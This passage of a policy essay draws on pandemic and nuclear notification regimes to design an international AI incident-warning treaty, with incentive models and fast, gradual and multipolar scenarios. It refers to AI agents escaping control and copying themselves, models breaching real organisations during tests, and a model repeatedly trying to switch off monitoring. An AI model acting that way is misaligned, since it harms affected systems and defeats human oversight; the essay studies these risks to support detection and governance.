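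Beijing may also have learned of the outbreak later than it should have. After SARS, China built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to the national authorities. The New York Times reported that hospitals in Wuhan instead deferred to local health officials, who were reluctant to pass on bad news. Similar delays could occur wherever an AI company's engineers have to go through management or a state agency to reach the national contact point.

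### What the official reviews concluded

The main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, *COVID-19* (2021), found that clinicians in Wuhan had spotted the unusual cases quickly but that the formal procedures for notifying and declaring an emergency were "much too slow". It described the alert system as "too slow — and too meek". The Panel's interim report, quoted in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*, had concluded that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January.

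Much of the Panel's criticism concerned what happened after the notification. It thought the outbreak already met the criteria for an international emergency on 22 January, when WHO's advisory committee first met and could not agree. WHO declared one eight days later. According to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*, the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month", because many more countries could have acted to contain the virus. Those governments had already been warned by a public declaration, a genetic sequence and television pictures of a locked-down city of 11 million people.

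The Panel partly blamed the regulations themselves. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes it calling the IHR a conservative instrument that constrains rapid action. The Panel also thought WHO should have acted on the precautionary principle when the early evidence was incomplete. In January 2021 it had already complained that news of an outbreak now travels faster than a country can formally report it. UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021) quotes its comparison of the alert system to "an analog system in a digital age".

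The IHR Review Committee, a separate group of 20 experts that WHO convened, disagreed. It found much of the text well considered and blamed the failure on how the regulations were implemented. In its view, many countries applied them only in part, did not know them well enough or deliberately ignored them, and WHO did not use all its powers.

The events at Wuhan give some support to both the Committee and the Panel. A state that promptly followed every article would have told WHO of the cluster in December and shared the genome as soon as its laboratories had it, which supports the Committee. But even after a prompt notification, WHO's only formal alarm would have been the declaration of an international emergency. In 2020 it had no intermediate level for an event that was worrying but unproven, so the advisory committee had to choose between that declaration and no alarm at all. For an AI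 treaty, the Committee's finding is a reason for training and enforcement, the Panel's is a reason for a graded alarm that a body can raise on incomplete evidence, and the two remedies are compatible.

The Review Committee's chair wrote in a November 2020 statement that the notification rules needed further study to understand why some countries were reluctant to report early and whether incentives would help (WHO, 2020). A year later, South Africa's experience gave governments another reason to hold back.

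### Omicron and the price of reporting

In the fourth week of November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana noticed a coronavirus variant with an unusual number of mutations. The earliest sample then known dated from 9 November. South Africa reported the variant to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. On 26 November WHO named it Omicron and classed it as a variant of concern.

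Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries on the evening of 25 November, within hours of the public announcement. The European Union's members followed, as did the United States, whose ban covered eight countries. WHO counted 56 countries with travel measures against the variant by 28 November, four days after South Africa's report. The South African foreign ministry protested that the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

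The bans were also poorly targeted. On 30 November the Dutch health institute reported finding Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported the variant, but the United States did not ban travellers from the Netherlands. South African scientists warned that the loss of flights was delaying deliveries of the chemicals they needed to study the variant, which threatened to slow research that other governments depended on. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States on 31 December, when Omicron was already spreading widely in both countries.

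Governments had reacted similarly to earlier outbreaks. The panel that reviewed WHO's Ebola response in 2015 found that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. In 2020, WHO's independent oversight committee reported that 100 member states, just over half of the total, had gone beyond WHO's travel advice during COVID-19 (reported in Devex's *WHO's independent body recommends review to draw lessons from pandemic*).

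The IHR let states take stricter measures than WHO advises if they have a scientific reason, and require them to explain to WHO any that significantly interfere with travel or trade. Some island countries, such as New Zealand, probably saved many lives by closing their borders in 2020. But WHO's advice cannot protect a country that reports an outbreak if half of the other governments may disregard that advice. A minister deciding whether to notify WHO has to consider how trading partners are likely to respond, and the experiences of Mexico, Guinea and South Africa all suggest that the response will be quick and costly.

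The effect on later reporting is harder to establish. The bans did not stop South African scientists from announcing two more Omicron subvariants in 2022. But South Africa has a free press and independent laboratories, so its government could hardly have kept a variant secret for long. Any deterrent effect would be stronger in countries where officials control the information, but there a decision not to report would not be visible, so no one could count such cases.

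The equivalent for AI would be a government blocking another country's models, or cutting that country's companies off from cloud computing, after an honest warning. Blocking one faulty model would be reasonable, much like isolating an infected traveller. Banning every AI product from the reporting country would repeat the mistake of the November 2021 travel bans, and would not stop copies of the faulty model already running elsewhere.

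### Three failures with different remedies

Late or useless warnings in these cases came from three separate failures: a government did not know of the danger, it knew and stayed silent, or it gave a warning and others did too little with it. Critics often describe all three as a breach of the duty to notify.

| Case | Did the government know? | Did it stay silent? | Did others respond well? |
|---|---|---|---|
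| Mexico, 2009 | It knew of illness, but not of a new virus until 23 April | No | Partly; many imposed needless restrictions |
| Guinea, 2014 | Not until March | No sign of it in March | No; serious help came months later |
| Wuhan, 2019–20 | Local officials by 27 December, national officials by 31 December at the latest | For days about the cluster, for longer about the genome | No; many governments waited through February |
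| South Africa, 2021 | Within about two weeks of the first known sample | No | Poorly; the bans came too late and on the wrong countries |

Only Wuhan is a clear case of silence, and even there the other two failures contributed. A legal duty to notify deals directly with silence, but it does little for a government that does not know about an outbreak. That government needs laboratories, trained staff and people who can report to their superiors without fear. The duty also does not make other governments act, which takes money, plans and somebody with authority to raise an alarm.

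The distinction also matters when judging an AI treaty. OpenAI was slow to detect the Medicare breach, so that case resembles Guinea more than Wuhan, and critics would be wrong to blame such a delay on the duty to notify.

Practice helps officials identify an outbreak. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*, a 2025 study of Uganda, found that the country dealt faster with diseases that had caused more than ten emergency activations in the previous decade. Officials were almost three times as likely to reach a laboratory diagnosis for these diseases at any given moment after detection as for other diseases, though the estimate is imprecise and the plausible range is about 1.3 to 6.6 times. The finding still fits Guinea's experience with Ebola. It is discouraging for AI, because the first serious incident of each kind will be unfamiliar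 to almost everyone.

### Practice under the amended rules

The 2024 amendments have bound most states for a little over a year, since 19 September 2025. No published study appears to compare notification delays before and after that date. A year would be short for such a comparison anyway, because WHO verifies few outbreaks each year and the mix of diseases and regions changes.

The amendments are unlikely to make warnings much faster. They keep the 24-hour limit for notification and add a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing one, but the Panel's criticism was about the weeks before any alarm. They also require each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, which might in time help ministries share information.

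Individual outbreaks from 2025 do not settle the question. In January, eight months before the new rules took effect, WHO heard from sources inside Tanzania about suspected cases of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. WHO warned other states, then published a notice on 14 January. Tanzania's health minister replied that the samples had tested negative, but on 20 January the president announced a confirmed case. The older rules led to a public warning within days, despite the government's denial, because WHO was willing to use them.

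In November, under the amended rules, Ethiopia confirmed its first Marburg outbreak within days of the first official reports of a suspected haemorrhagic fever. But Rwanda had also announced its first Marburg outbreak promptly in September 2024, before the amendments took effect. Both governments wanted foreign vaccines and treatments and could expect to get them sooner by reporting.

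## How to make states report rather than conceal

Rwanda and Ethiopia could expect foreign help when they reported Marburg, but Russia had nothing similar to gain from admitting to the ruthenium-106 release of 2017. A treaty can influence such decisions by changing what a government gains from reporting an incident and what it risks by hiding one.

### When reporting is the better choice

The inequality below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that reporting an AI incident costs a government $R$, in bans on its companies' products, lost sales and embarrassment, and brings foreign help worth $B$. If the government conceals the incident, others expose it with probability $p$. It then bears the same cost $R$ plus a penalty $L$ for the concealment. Reporting costs $R - B$ and concealment costs $p(R + L)$ on average, so reporting is the better choice when

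$$p > \frac{R - B}{R + L}$$

With $R = 10$, $B = 2$ and $L = 6$, the government should report if it expects more than a 50% chance of exposure. Raising the penalty $L$ to 30 lowers that threshold to 20%.

This assumes that the government already knows about the incident. A government that never looked has concealed nothing, so if others discover the incident it pays $R$ but not $L$. Looking for incidents and reporting them is cheaper than staying ignorant only when

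$$p > \frac{R - B}{R}$$

The penalty $L$ does not appear in this second inequality.

| | $R$ | $B$ | $L$ | Reports what it knows if $p$ exceeds | Looks for incidents if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Heavier penalty | 10 | 2 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| More help | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Less retaliation | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

With the heavier penalty and a 30% chance of exposure, a state can expect to lose 8 by reporting an incident, 12 by concealing it and 3 by not knowing about it. A minister facing these losses would report any incident officials found, but would prefer that they not find one. More help and less retaliation for states that report would make reporting more attractive relative to both concealment and ignorance. So would a separate penalty for not looking, such as failing to make a company search its records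 after a first break-in.

The calculation leaves out the damage an incident does at home, which gives every government some reason to look for incidents. It also treats exposure as equally likely whether or not the government looks.

### What the published models add

Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, modelled a government with uncertain evidence of an outbreak, for which a report brings medical help but also trade sanctions. In the simplest version, from Malani and Laxminarayan's 2007 draft, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, the government reports if

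$$S \le [\pi(0) - \pi(c)]\,y$$

Here $S$ is the cost of the sanctions and $y$ is the loss of life at home if the outbreak becomes an epidemic. The probability of an epidemic is $\pi(0)$ without help and $\pi(c)$ with an amount $c$ of help, so the right-hand side is the value of the help. Nobody exposes a hidden outbreak in this version, so a government reports only if the help is worth at least as much as the sanctions cost.

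Reporting sometimes leaves a state worse off. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned Peruvian food, and the country lost $790 million in food sales and tourism. According to the 2007 draft, this far exceeded what the epidemic cost Peru in health and productivity.

The government in the model also decides beforehand how much to spend on finding outbreaks. If it expects to lose by reporting them, it has less reason to find them. *The right combination of carrots and sticks* (Resources, 2009), a plain-language account of the same work, describes sanctions as discouraging governments from looking for outbreaks as well as from reporting them.

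One of the model's less obvious results is that some sanctions encourage reporting. Trading partners may restrict imports from a country because they fear an outbreak it has not reported, as Vietnam did in 2005 when it banned poultry from 16 countries. A country that is already losing trade has less to lose by reporting. The equivalent for AI would be a government barring foreign AI agents from its hospitals unless their home state has a working system for reporting incidents.

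Such bans would hit careful and careless states alike unless somebody could tell them apart. Malani and Laxminarayan suggest voluntary audits. The safest countries would ask for one first, to escape suspicion. The average risk among the rest would then rise, which would give the next-safest countries a reason to ask, and so on until only the riskiest remained unaudited. This argument is theoretical, and it depends on importers rewarding the countries that pass.

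The model also shows that better diagnostic tests can reduce reporting. When tests are accurate, trading partners take a report more seriously and respond more harshly, and they worry less about a country that reports nothing. Both effects make silence more attractive. Rumours and other informal sources are less likely to discourage reporting, because they make partners more suspicious of a silent country. The model does not establish which effect is stronger in practice. Still, it gives a reason not to rely only on better monitoring inside AI companies, since the company or its government can keep the results to itself.

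### Evidence that governments respond to incentives

Slow reporting often has mundane causes. In the survey for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, 23 of the 56 field epidemiologists who responded said that staff being too busy to report an outbreak had a high impact, and another 26 said it had some. But Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, analysed how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found that unwillingness also caused delays.

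Meningitis in Africa is close to a natural experiment, because governments' incentives to report outbreaks changed twice. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine was expensive, and governments may have feared that reporting meningitis would draw Saudi attention to their citizens. In 1996, after a large epidemic south of the Sahara, an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an outbreak, which gave governments a reason to report.

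*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared the reports of 54 African countries across these periods. Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting cases each year. Once countries received vaccine for reporting, about 6% more countries reported each year. Measles reporting showed no comparable changes, although the evidence for the decline under the Saudi rule is weaker when measles is used as the comparison.

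Most of the countries that stopped reporting were outside the "meningitis belt", where large epidemics are common. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that a country with few past cases could plausibly claim to have none, but that nobody would have believed this from a country in the belt. In the inequality, $p$ was lower outside the belt.

The study cannot prove that incentives caused the changes. The vaccine programme also introduced a standard method of reporting, which probably raised the numbers on its own. But a better method should have helped most inside the belt, and the increase was larger outside it. This makes the incentive explanation fairly convincing, at least for a disease where governments badly wanted the reward.

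### How outsiders detect nuclear accidents and outbreaks

Radiation crosses borders, so other states can measure it with their own instruments. Automatic probes record the dose rate continuously and can raise an alarm within minutes, but they detect only fairly large increases and cannot identify the substance. Other stations pump air through a filter for a day or a week, and a laboratory then identifies the radioactive substances on the filter by the energy of their gamma rays. This takes longer but detects minute traces. European governments exchange readings from thousands of probes, and the test-ban treaty provides for 80 air-sampling stations around the world.

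The Early Notification Convention does not connect these instruments to any duty to answer, so the IAEA could take no further step when no state would explain the ruthenium.

The International Health Regulations do have further steps, in Articles 9 and 10:

1. WHO may use reports from unofficial sources. It assesses them and asks the state concerned to verify them before acting on them.
2. The state must reply, or at least acknowledge the request, within 24 hours. It must also send the information it has.
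3. If the event might become an international emergency, WHO offers to assess it together with the state.
4. If the state refuses, WHO may share what it knows with other states "when justified by the magnitude of the public health risk".

The 2024 amendments changed Article 10 but not Article 9, according to the list in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (2024). A drafter should therefore copy the wording from the consolidated text that WHO lists as current since 19 September 2025.

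SARS shows why it matters whether WHO can warn its members without the consent of the affected state. According to Ge's *Empowered by Information* (2025), WHO had an early alert on 27 November 2002, when a Canadian system that scans news media picked up signs of influenza in southern China. WHO asked the Chinese government about it but got no confirmation. Under the rules of the time, WHO could not warn other states without China's consent, and China confirmed the outbreak only in February, eleven weeks after the alert.

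Ge argues that WHO's new power to publish without a state's consent mainly changed the incentives of politically isolated states. Countries with close ties to the United States and its allies can expect help and few bans, so they report anyway. Isolated countries expect bans and little help, so they used to keep quiet, but after the reform silence no longer protected them. Ge counted WHO's published outbreak notices before and after the reform and found that they increased for states politically distant from the United States and its allies, but not for states distant from China or Russia.

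There are reasons to doubt the result in Ge's 2022 draft of *Empowered by Information*. Its reform period starts in 2005, soon after SARS had frightened governments everywhere. The draft also found no similar pattern for economic ties, which is odd if fear of lost trade kept states from reporting. Still, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* likewise concludes that WHO's access to unofficial sources gives states less reason to hide outbreaks.

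The finding is only partly encouraging for AI, because many countries depend on American models and would find them hard to ban. The threat of publication would therefore probably put less pressure on the United States than on a small country with one promising AI company.

### Who could detect an AI incident from outside

An escaped AI agent leaves traces only in the systems it uses or attacks, and emits nothing that a neighbouring state's instruments can detect. Different people hold different parts of the evidence. Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that a developer may see how an incident starts but not the harm it does elsewhere. A victim usually sees the harm but not how the incident started.

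The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern, since the company disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. A treaty body that collected such disclosures and sent the network addresses and times to every large developer might have shortened the delay, because developers could have searched their own records for a match.

In other cases, disclosure depended on the developer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic may have told the victims or the authorities earlier, but the public heard at least three months after the tests began. In the Medicare case, too,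 the developer knew first. In all these cases, the owners of the affected systems presumably had records of what happened, but they may have had no reason to check them or no way to recognise an AI agent in them.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers tell the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and adds that consumers and companies building on a model may also need a way to report. The same is true of outside testers. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies, the outside laboratory running the test probably had the most complete logs, so a law requiring only developers to report would have missed the people best placed to know.

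| Possible source | What it can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Logins, changed files, damage | May not know that an AI agent was involved |
| Security firms | The same intruder in several customers' networks | Contracts may forbid them to tell other governments |
| Government testing institutes | Misbehaviour during their own tests | Their government decides whether to warn others |
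| Staff of AI companies | The company's own evidence and internal discussion | They risk their jobs, and sometimes prosecution |

None of these sources comes close to the coverage of a radiation network, but they could still start a procedure like the one in Article 10. A hospital's logs and a security firm's report would be enough for a treaty body to ask the developer's state a specific question. If the state answered with a false denial, that denial would be on record if more evidence appeared. The body would have to judge whether the evidence was reliable, since a government could plant logs to embarrass a rival.

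### Staff who speak out

Employees often know of an incident before anyone outside the company, and they can say whether managers knew. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they disclose a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. But the law does not mention foreign governments or international bodies, so an engineer who warned Australia directly about a breach of an Australian system could not count on its protection, and secrecy laws might make the warning a crime.

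U4, an anti-corruption research centre, observes that governments that conceal outbreaks may also threaten people who speak out, as the Wuhan police did with Li Wenliang. Employees can rely least on their own government's protection when that government wants to conceal an incident, so an AI treaty could let AI company employees write to the treaty body in confidence. Article 9 of the IHR allows WHO to keep a source confidential only where this is duly justified. The AI treaty should make confidentiality the default for these employees, and the treaty body could question the state without revealing who prompted it to ask.

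This creates a risk of false or malicious tips. The risk is tolerable if a tip only prompts the body to ask a question, and the body needs other evidence before it warns anyone.

### Making an honest report cheaper

The meningitis programme worked by giving reporting countries something they needed. Most countries could use similar help after an AI incident, such as engineers who can remove an agent from a power company's network. The United States and China have more expertise than anyone who might offer such help, but they may need action abroad, such as another government ordering a cloud company to shut down copies of an escaped agent. A treaty could promise such action to any state that reports promptly.

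Assistance can also make people careless. *Resources* notes that countries are less likely to take preventive measures when they have plenty of capacity to control outbreaks, much as banks take more risks when they expect a rescue. So the company responsible for an incident should pay for the assistance, even if the government that reported the incident does not.

Limits on retaliation against states that report have worked poorly in health. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* describes how governments that failed to report outbreaks under the old regulations pointed to the losses of countries that had reported them. The current regulations restrict such retaliation, but they did not prevent the travel bans during the Ebola epidemic or after South Africa reported Omicron.

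Another reason to be sceptical of limits on trade sanctions, according to Malani and Laxminarayan, is that sanctions can slow the spread of a disease. They prefer more medical aid and perhaps payments to offset a reporting country's losses. Their objection is weaker for AI. Banning all of a country's AI products would do little to stop an agent that is already loose, so states would give up less protection by agreeing not to impose such a ban. A treaty could allow restrictions on the faulty model and require governments to justify anything broader in writing. It could also reward fast reporting by tying the permitted restrictions to how far the incident had spread when the state reported it. Governments would break these rules too, but perhaps less often if they had to explain themselves within days.

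Companies need a similar assurance, because a government cannot report what they hide from it. Besides the no-blame principle of its accident investigators, aviation offers a precedent in the United States, where pilots and others can report safety problems to a confidential system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA took this on in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confide in the body that could take away their licences. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot with a recent violation cannot use it.

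These conditions would suit an AI law fairly well. A company that reported within 24 hours would face no penalty for the incident itself, unless it had acted deliberately or ignored an earlier warning about the same fault. It would still have to compensate victims. The comparison with pilots is imperfect, because pilots rarely profit from their mistakes. A company can save money by skipping a safeguard, and immunity from all consequences would reward it for doing so.

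The treaty could state that notifying other governments of an incident is not an admission of responsibility. Foreign ministry lawyers would then have one less reason to hold a notification back.

### Publicity and liability

An international body can impose few penalties, and publicity is the easiest to use. It hurts most when the government cares what the people who hear the criticism think of it. WHO's public criticism during SARS embarrassed China, but two years of published evidence about the ruthenium did not change Russia's position.

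The body may also be reluctant to use it. In Ge's model, any member that WHO overrides can obstruct its later work. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by making publication automatic. If a state had not answered a question within 24 hours, every contact point would receive the question and a notice that the state had not replied. Since nobody would have to decide whether to shame the state, it could not lobby anyone to spare it.

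Governments can also avoid publicity by giving an incident a less alarming name. U4 mentions a cholera outbreak in India that officials reported as gastroenteritis, and bird flu in Thailand that was reported as "avian cholera". An AI ministry could just as easily call a loss of control a configuration error. This is another reason to ask states for facts, such as whether the developer could stop the agent, before asking them to classify the incident.

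Liability has rarely worked between states. No government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl. When Missouri sued China over COVID-19 in American courts, state immunity blocked the claims about concealment, and only the claim that China had hoarded protective equipment went ahead.

Claims against companies are more promising, because national courts can enforce them. The law could make a developer fully liable for any harm that occurred after its reporting deadline, so that each day of delay became more expensive. But a company that is liable only for what it knows may stop investigating. Jennifer Arlen, a legal scholar, described this problem in 1994 for companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. An internal investigation may prevent some crimes, but it also produces evidence against the company. The deadline should therefore run from when a reasonable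 search would have found the incident.

### Secret development

All of this depends on outsiders being able to discover a concealed incident. A government could train and test a dangerous model in a closed military laboratory, where an accident might leave no victim, no commercial logs and no employee free to talk. If the chance of exposure were 2%, then with $R = 10$ and $B = 2$ the penalty would have to exceed 390 before reporting became the better choice. That is 39 times the cost of reporting, which is more than any treaty body could impose.

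A duty to warn concerns events that may reach other states, which partly answers the problem of concealment. An agent that has left the laboratory and entered foreign systems leaves traces there, like any other intruder. This answer is reasonable for most break-ins, but weak where the first trace abroad is the catastrophe itself, or where the secret accident is a near miss from which other developers urgently need to learn.

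Large AI projects are also hard to hide completely, because they need thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and buildings that satellites can photograph. Other governments can learn from this evidence that a laboratory exists and roughly how big it is, so they know whom to ask. They cannot learn from it whether a particular incident happened there, and they will also miss a small project that starts from a stolen or downloaded model.

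Inspectors on site would see much more. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear regulator stationed at least two staff at every plant, as Ortega recounts. A government could do the same at its AI companies, which would at least stop a company from hiding an accident from its own government. Other states would benefit only if the inspectors were foreign or international, and a government with a secret military programme is unlikely to let them in.

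When nobody else can detect an incident, a government has a reason to report it only if the help it would get outweighs the harm of disclosure. That may be the case if an AI agent has escaped and the government cannot stop it alone. If the laboratory has already contained the accident, the government gains little by revealing it, and a binding duty will probably not make it report.

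## Testing both models against fast, gradual and multipolar AI scenarios

The AI break-ins of 2026 did limited harm. The main reason for a warning treaty is the worse cases that AI risk researchers describe, which fall roughly into three groups.

### Where the scenarios come from

The fast scenario draws mostly on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which classified an AI system's transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it as fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or longer. For a warning treaty, the important interval is between the first sign of trouble and the moment when nobody can stop it. A drafter can therefore use "fast" for any case in which an AI system gains dangerous power or escapes control within hours, days or weeks. The system need not be superhuman, since a good hacking agent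 with copies of itself on rented servers would be enough.

In the gradual scenario, people lose control in small steps over years. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and consent. As AI systems do more of the work, that need weakens, and people could lose most of their influence even if no system disobeyed an order.

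In a multipolar scenario, several states or companies hold powerful AI systems that compete or clash. Bostrom contrasted this with a world in which one system dominates. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in a 2021 essay that many companies' systems could interact disastrously even if each system worked as its owner intended. A more immediate worry for governments is that one side may mistake the other's accident for an attack.

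The scenarios can overlap, since a society that has gradually given AI agents control of its power grid is also more exposed to a fast failure. But they require different things of a warning system. To work in a given scenario, each model needs a trigger that covers the event, a deadline short enough to help, somebody able to detect the danger, and a government with a reason to report it.

### Fast: how much a late warning can still save

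A foreign government could hear of an incident 18 days after detection under California's ordinary company deadline, 4 days after under a 24-hour deadline, and 2 days after if the event is on an always-notify list.

Whether these delays are too long depends on how quickly the incident spreads. Suppose an escaped agent controls one network when its developer notices, and the number it controls doubles every $d$ days. After $t$ days it controls

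$$N(t) = 2^{t/d}$$

networks, until it has taken all those it is able to enter. The table assumes that there are 10,000 of these.

| Doubling time | Agent has all 10,000 after | Networks lost when a 2-day warning arrives | When a 4-day warning arrives | When an 18-day warning arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13 hours | All | All | All |
| 6 hours | 3.3 days | 256 | All | All |
| 1 day | 13 days | 4 | 16 | All |
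| 3 days | 40 days | 2 | 3 | 64 |

The numbers are invented, and a real agent would speed up or slow down as it met different defences. If the number of compromised networks doubles daily, the 18-day warning arrives almost five days after the last network is compromised, but the 4-day warning arrives while more than 99% are still safe. If the number doubles every six hours, only the 2-day warning arrives in time, and operators who then need two days to change their passwords and fix the vulnerability will still finish too late.

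Software far simpler than an AI agent has already spread faster than anything in the table. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, a 2003 study by David Moore and colleagues, describes a self-copying program released that January. At first, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the program had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet, before any government could have approved or translated a diplomatic message.

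These examples are also generous in starting the clock at detection, which can come late. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack had ended. A system as capable as the ones Bostrom had in mind might hide its copies or forge messages while officials were drafting the notice. The critics of notification are probably right that, in the most extreme version of the fast scenario, a warning would tell other governments what was happening to them without giving them anything useful to do.

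For less extreme versions there are some good replies.

Slammer exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, and those six months were the time to act. A duty to warn that began before any harm could likewise leave time to act on AI. Gomez and colleagues set three conditions: there is little time to intervene, no single organisation can see the whole path to the harm, and severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts. A stolen model that can run large cyberattacks would meet all three. An agent that has copied itself out of a laboratory but has not yet attacked anything might also meet them.

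Governments could also agree on earlier signs. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe presenting a method for this to Chinese experts in April. Intelligence agencies watch for agreed indicators of a coming crisis, and the method applies this practice to AI systems that may be escaping control. One indicator might be that a model repeatedly tries to switch off the monitoring during tests. However, people ignore early signs. The owners of the machines that Slammer infected had been told about the flaw, but many had not installed the patch.

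Another reply is to automate the relay. A company could send a warning about a listed event to its own government and to the treaty body at the same moment, and the body's computers could forward it to every contact point within seconds. The delay after detection would then be the time the company needed to recognise the event. Many governments would dislike this, because other states would learn of an accident as soon as they did. As a compromise, the government could approve the wording of a few standard messages in advance and keep the right to stop one within, say, an hour. An hour would be too long for a program like Slammer, but not for most of the cases in the table.

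A warning that comes too late for the first victims can still protect later ones. If the number of victims keeps doubling, half of them are hit in the last doubling period. In May 2017, the WannaCry program locked computers in many countries, including in British hospitals. Within hours, a British researcher accidentally switched it off by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading. This came too late for the first hospitals, but many organisations elsewhere, particularly in the United States, escaped the worst of the attack.

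The nuclear model has the better deadline for a fast scenario, because it requires states to give notice "forthwith", while the health model allows 24 hours. But the nuclear process may not start if the developer's government has noticed nothing. The health model handles this better, because WHO can start asking questions after a report from a victim. Its time limits were reasonable for viruses that travel by aeroplane, but they are too slow for an AI agent that spreads in hours.

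Governments have stronger incentives to report in a fast scenario than in most others. A government that cannot stop an escaped AI agent by itself has much to gain from help and is likely to be found out if it stays silent. A government that wrongly believes it has contained the agent has neither reason to report.

### Gradual: harm without an event

Karson and Koh define an AI incident, for their proposed US-China channel, as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow-onset problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, because these call for sustained repair instead of an emergency response. This is sensible for a hotline, since a duty officer can't do anything immediate about a trend.

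But it does not cover the gradual scenario, and neither would the older treaties. Under both treaties, states report events that have happened. If people slowly stop checking an AI system's decisions, no single day brings a change large enough to report.

Gomez and colleagues call such a harm a standing condition. It is spread over a large population, is mild in most individual cases, and has no clear beginning or end and no single incident to isolate. They distinguish it from a hazard because the harm is already occurring. Besides the signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users, they cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It found a severe potential for "disempowerment", roughly the undermining of a person's own judgement, in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which can still be a large number for a popular chatbot. The rate rose between late 2024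 and late 2025.

An ordinary trigger handles such a condition badly. The harm is always present and always crosses borders, so a literal reading would require a notification every day. If officials decide that a permanent condition is not an incident, they never send one. Severity scales add to the difficulty. In the trial of the eight criteria, neither the mental distress case nor the sexualised images reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine these scores.

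Gomez and colleagues borrow their remedy from finance. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud, so it compares its losses with a baseline and raises the alarm when they exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, the reportable event would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. They propose agreeing on categories of harm, then measuring continuously, then setting tolerances. Categories come first because two companies that define a harm differently cannot share a baseline.

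Annex 1 of the 2005 health regulations requires countries to be able to detect disease or death "above expected levels for the particular time and place". A health official who sees 40 cases of meningitis can compare that number with the usual one for the season, but nobody can yet make that kind of comparison for AI incidents.

### A worked example with an invented baseline

Suppose the parties to a treaty agree to track the share of chatbot conversations that seriously undermine a user's judgement. They take 2027 as their baseline and find 80 such conversations per 100,000. They agree that a state must notify the others if the rate at one of its companies exceeds 100 in any month, or stays above 88 for three months in a row.

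| Month in 2028 | Rate per 100,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January | 81 | No notice |
| February | 84 | No notice |
| March | 89 | No notice; first month above 88 |
| April | 91 | No notice; second month |
| May | 93 | Notify: three months above 88 |
| June | 104 | Notify: above 100 |

The May notice would report how much the rate had risen since the baseline year (about a sixth), when the rise began, and which model versions were in use. Other governments could then check whether the same thing was happening to their own citizens, or ask the company what it had changed in March. There would be no emergency, so it would hardly matter if the notice took two weeks.

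The scheme needs a lot of data. If the company checks a random million conversations a month, it should find about 800 serious cases. Chance alone will usually move that number by about 28, the square root of 800, so a count above 1,000 almost certainly reflects a real change. If the company checks only 20,000 conversations, it should find about 16 cases, and the limit is 20. Chance alone would push the count over that limit in about one month in eight.

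The parties would also need:

- one definition of a serious case, and the same test for it at every company
- samples drawn at random, with the total number of conversations
- figures for each country, since a sharp rise in a small one can disappear in the world average
- the dates on which companies released or altered their models
- an outside check, because a company could lower its rate by changing how it counts

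Gomez and colleagues point out that private developers hold most of the relevant data and that few AI incidents have been recorded so far. Without common rules, each developer will in effect set its own baseline.

The choice of baseline year matters more than it may seem. Suppose the rate rises by 10% a year and the parties reset the baseline every January to the previous year's average. Neither tolerance need ever be exceeded, yet after ten years the rate would be

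$$80 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 207$$

per 100,000, more than two and a half times where it began. With the baseline fixed at the 2027 figure, the three-month rule would have required a notice in the second year. A moving baseline suits a bank, which wants to know about this month's unusual fraud. For a gradual loss of control it would hide the very thing the parties wanted to see.

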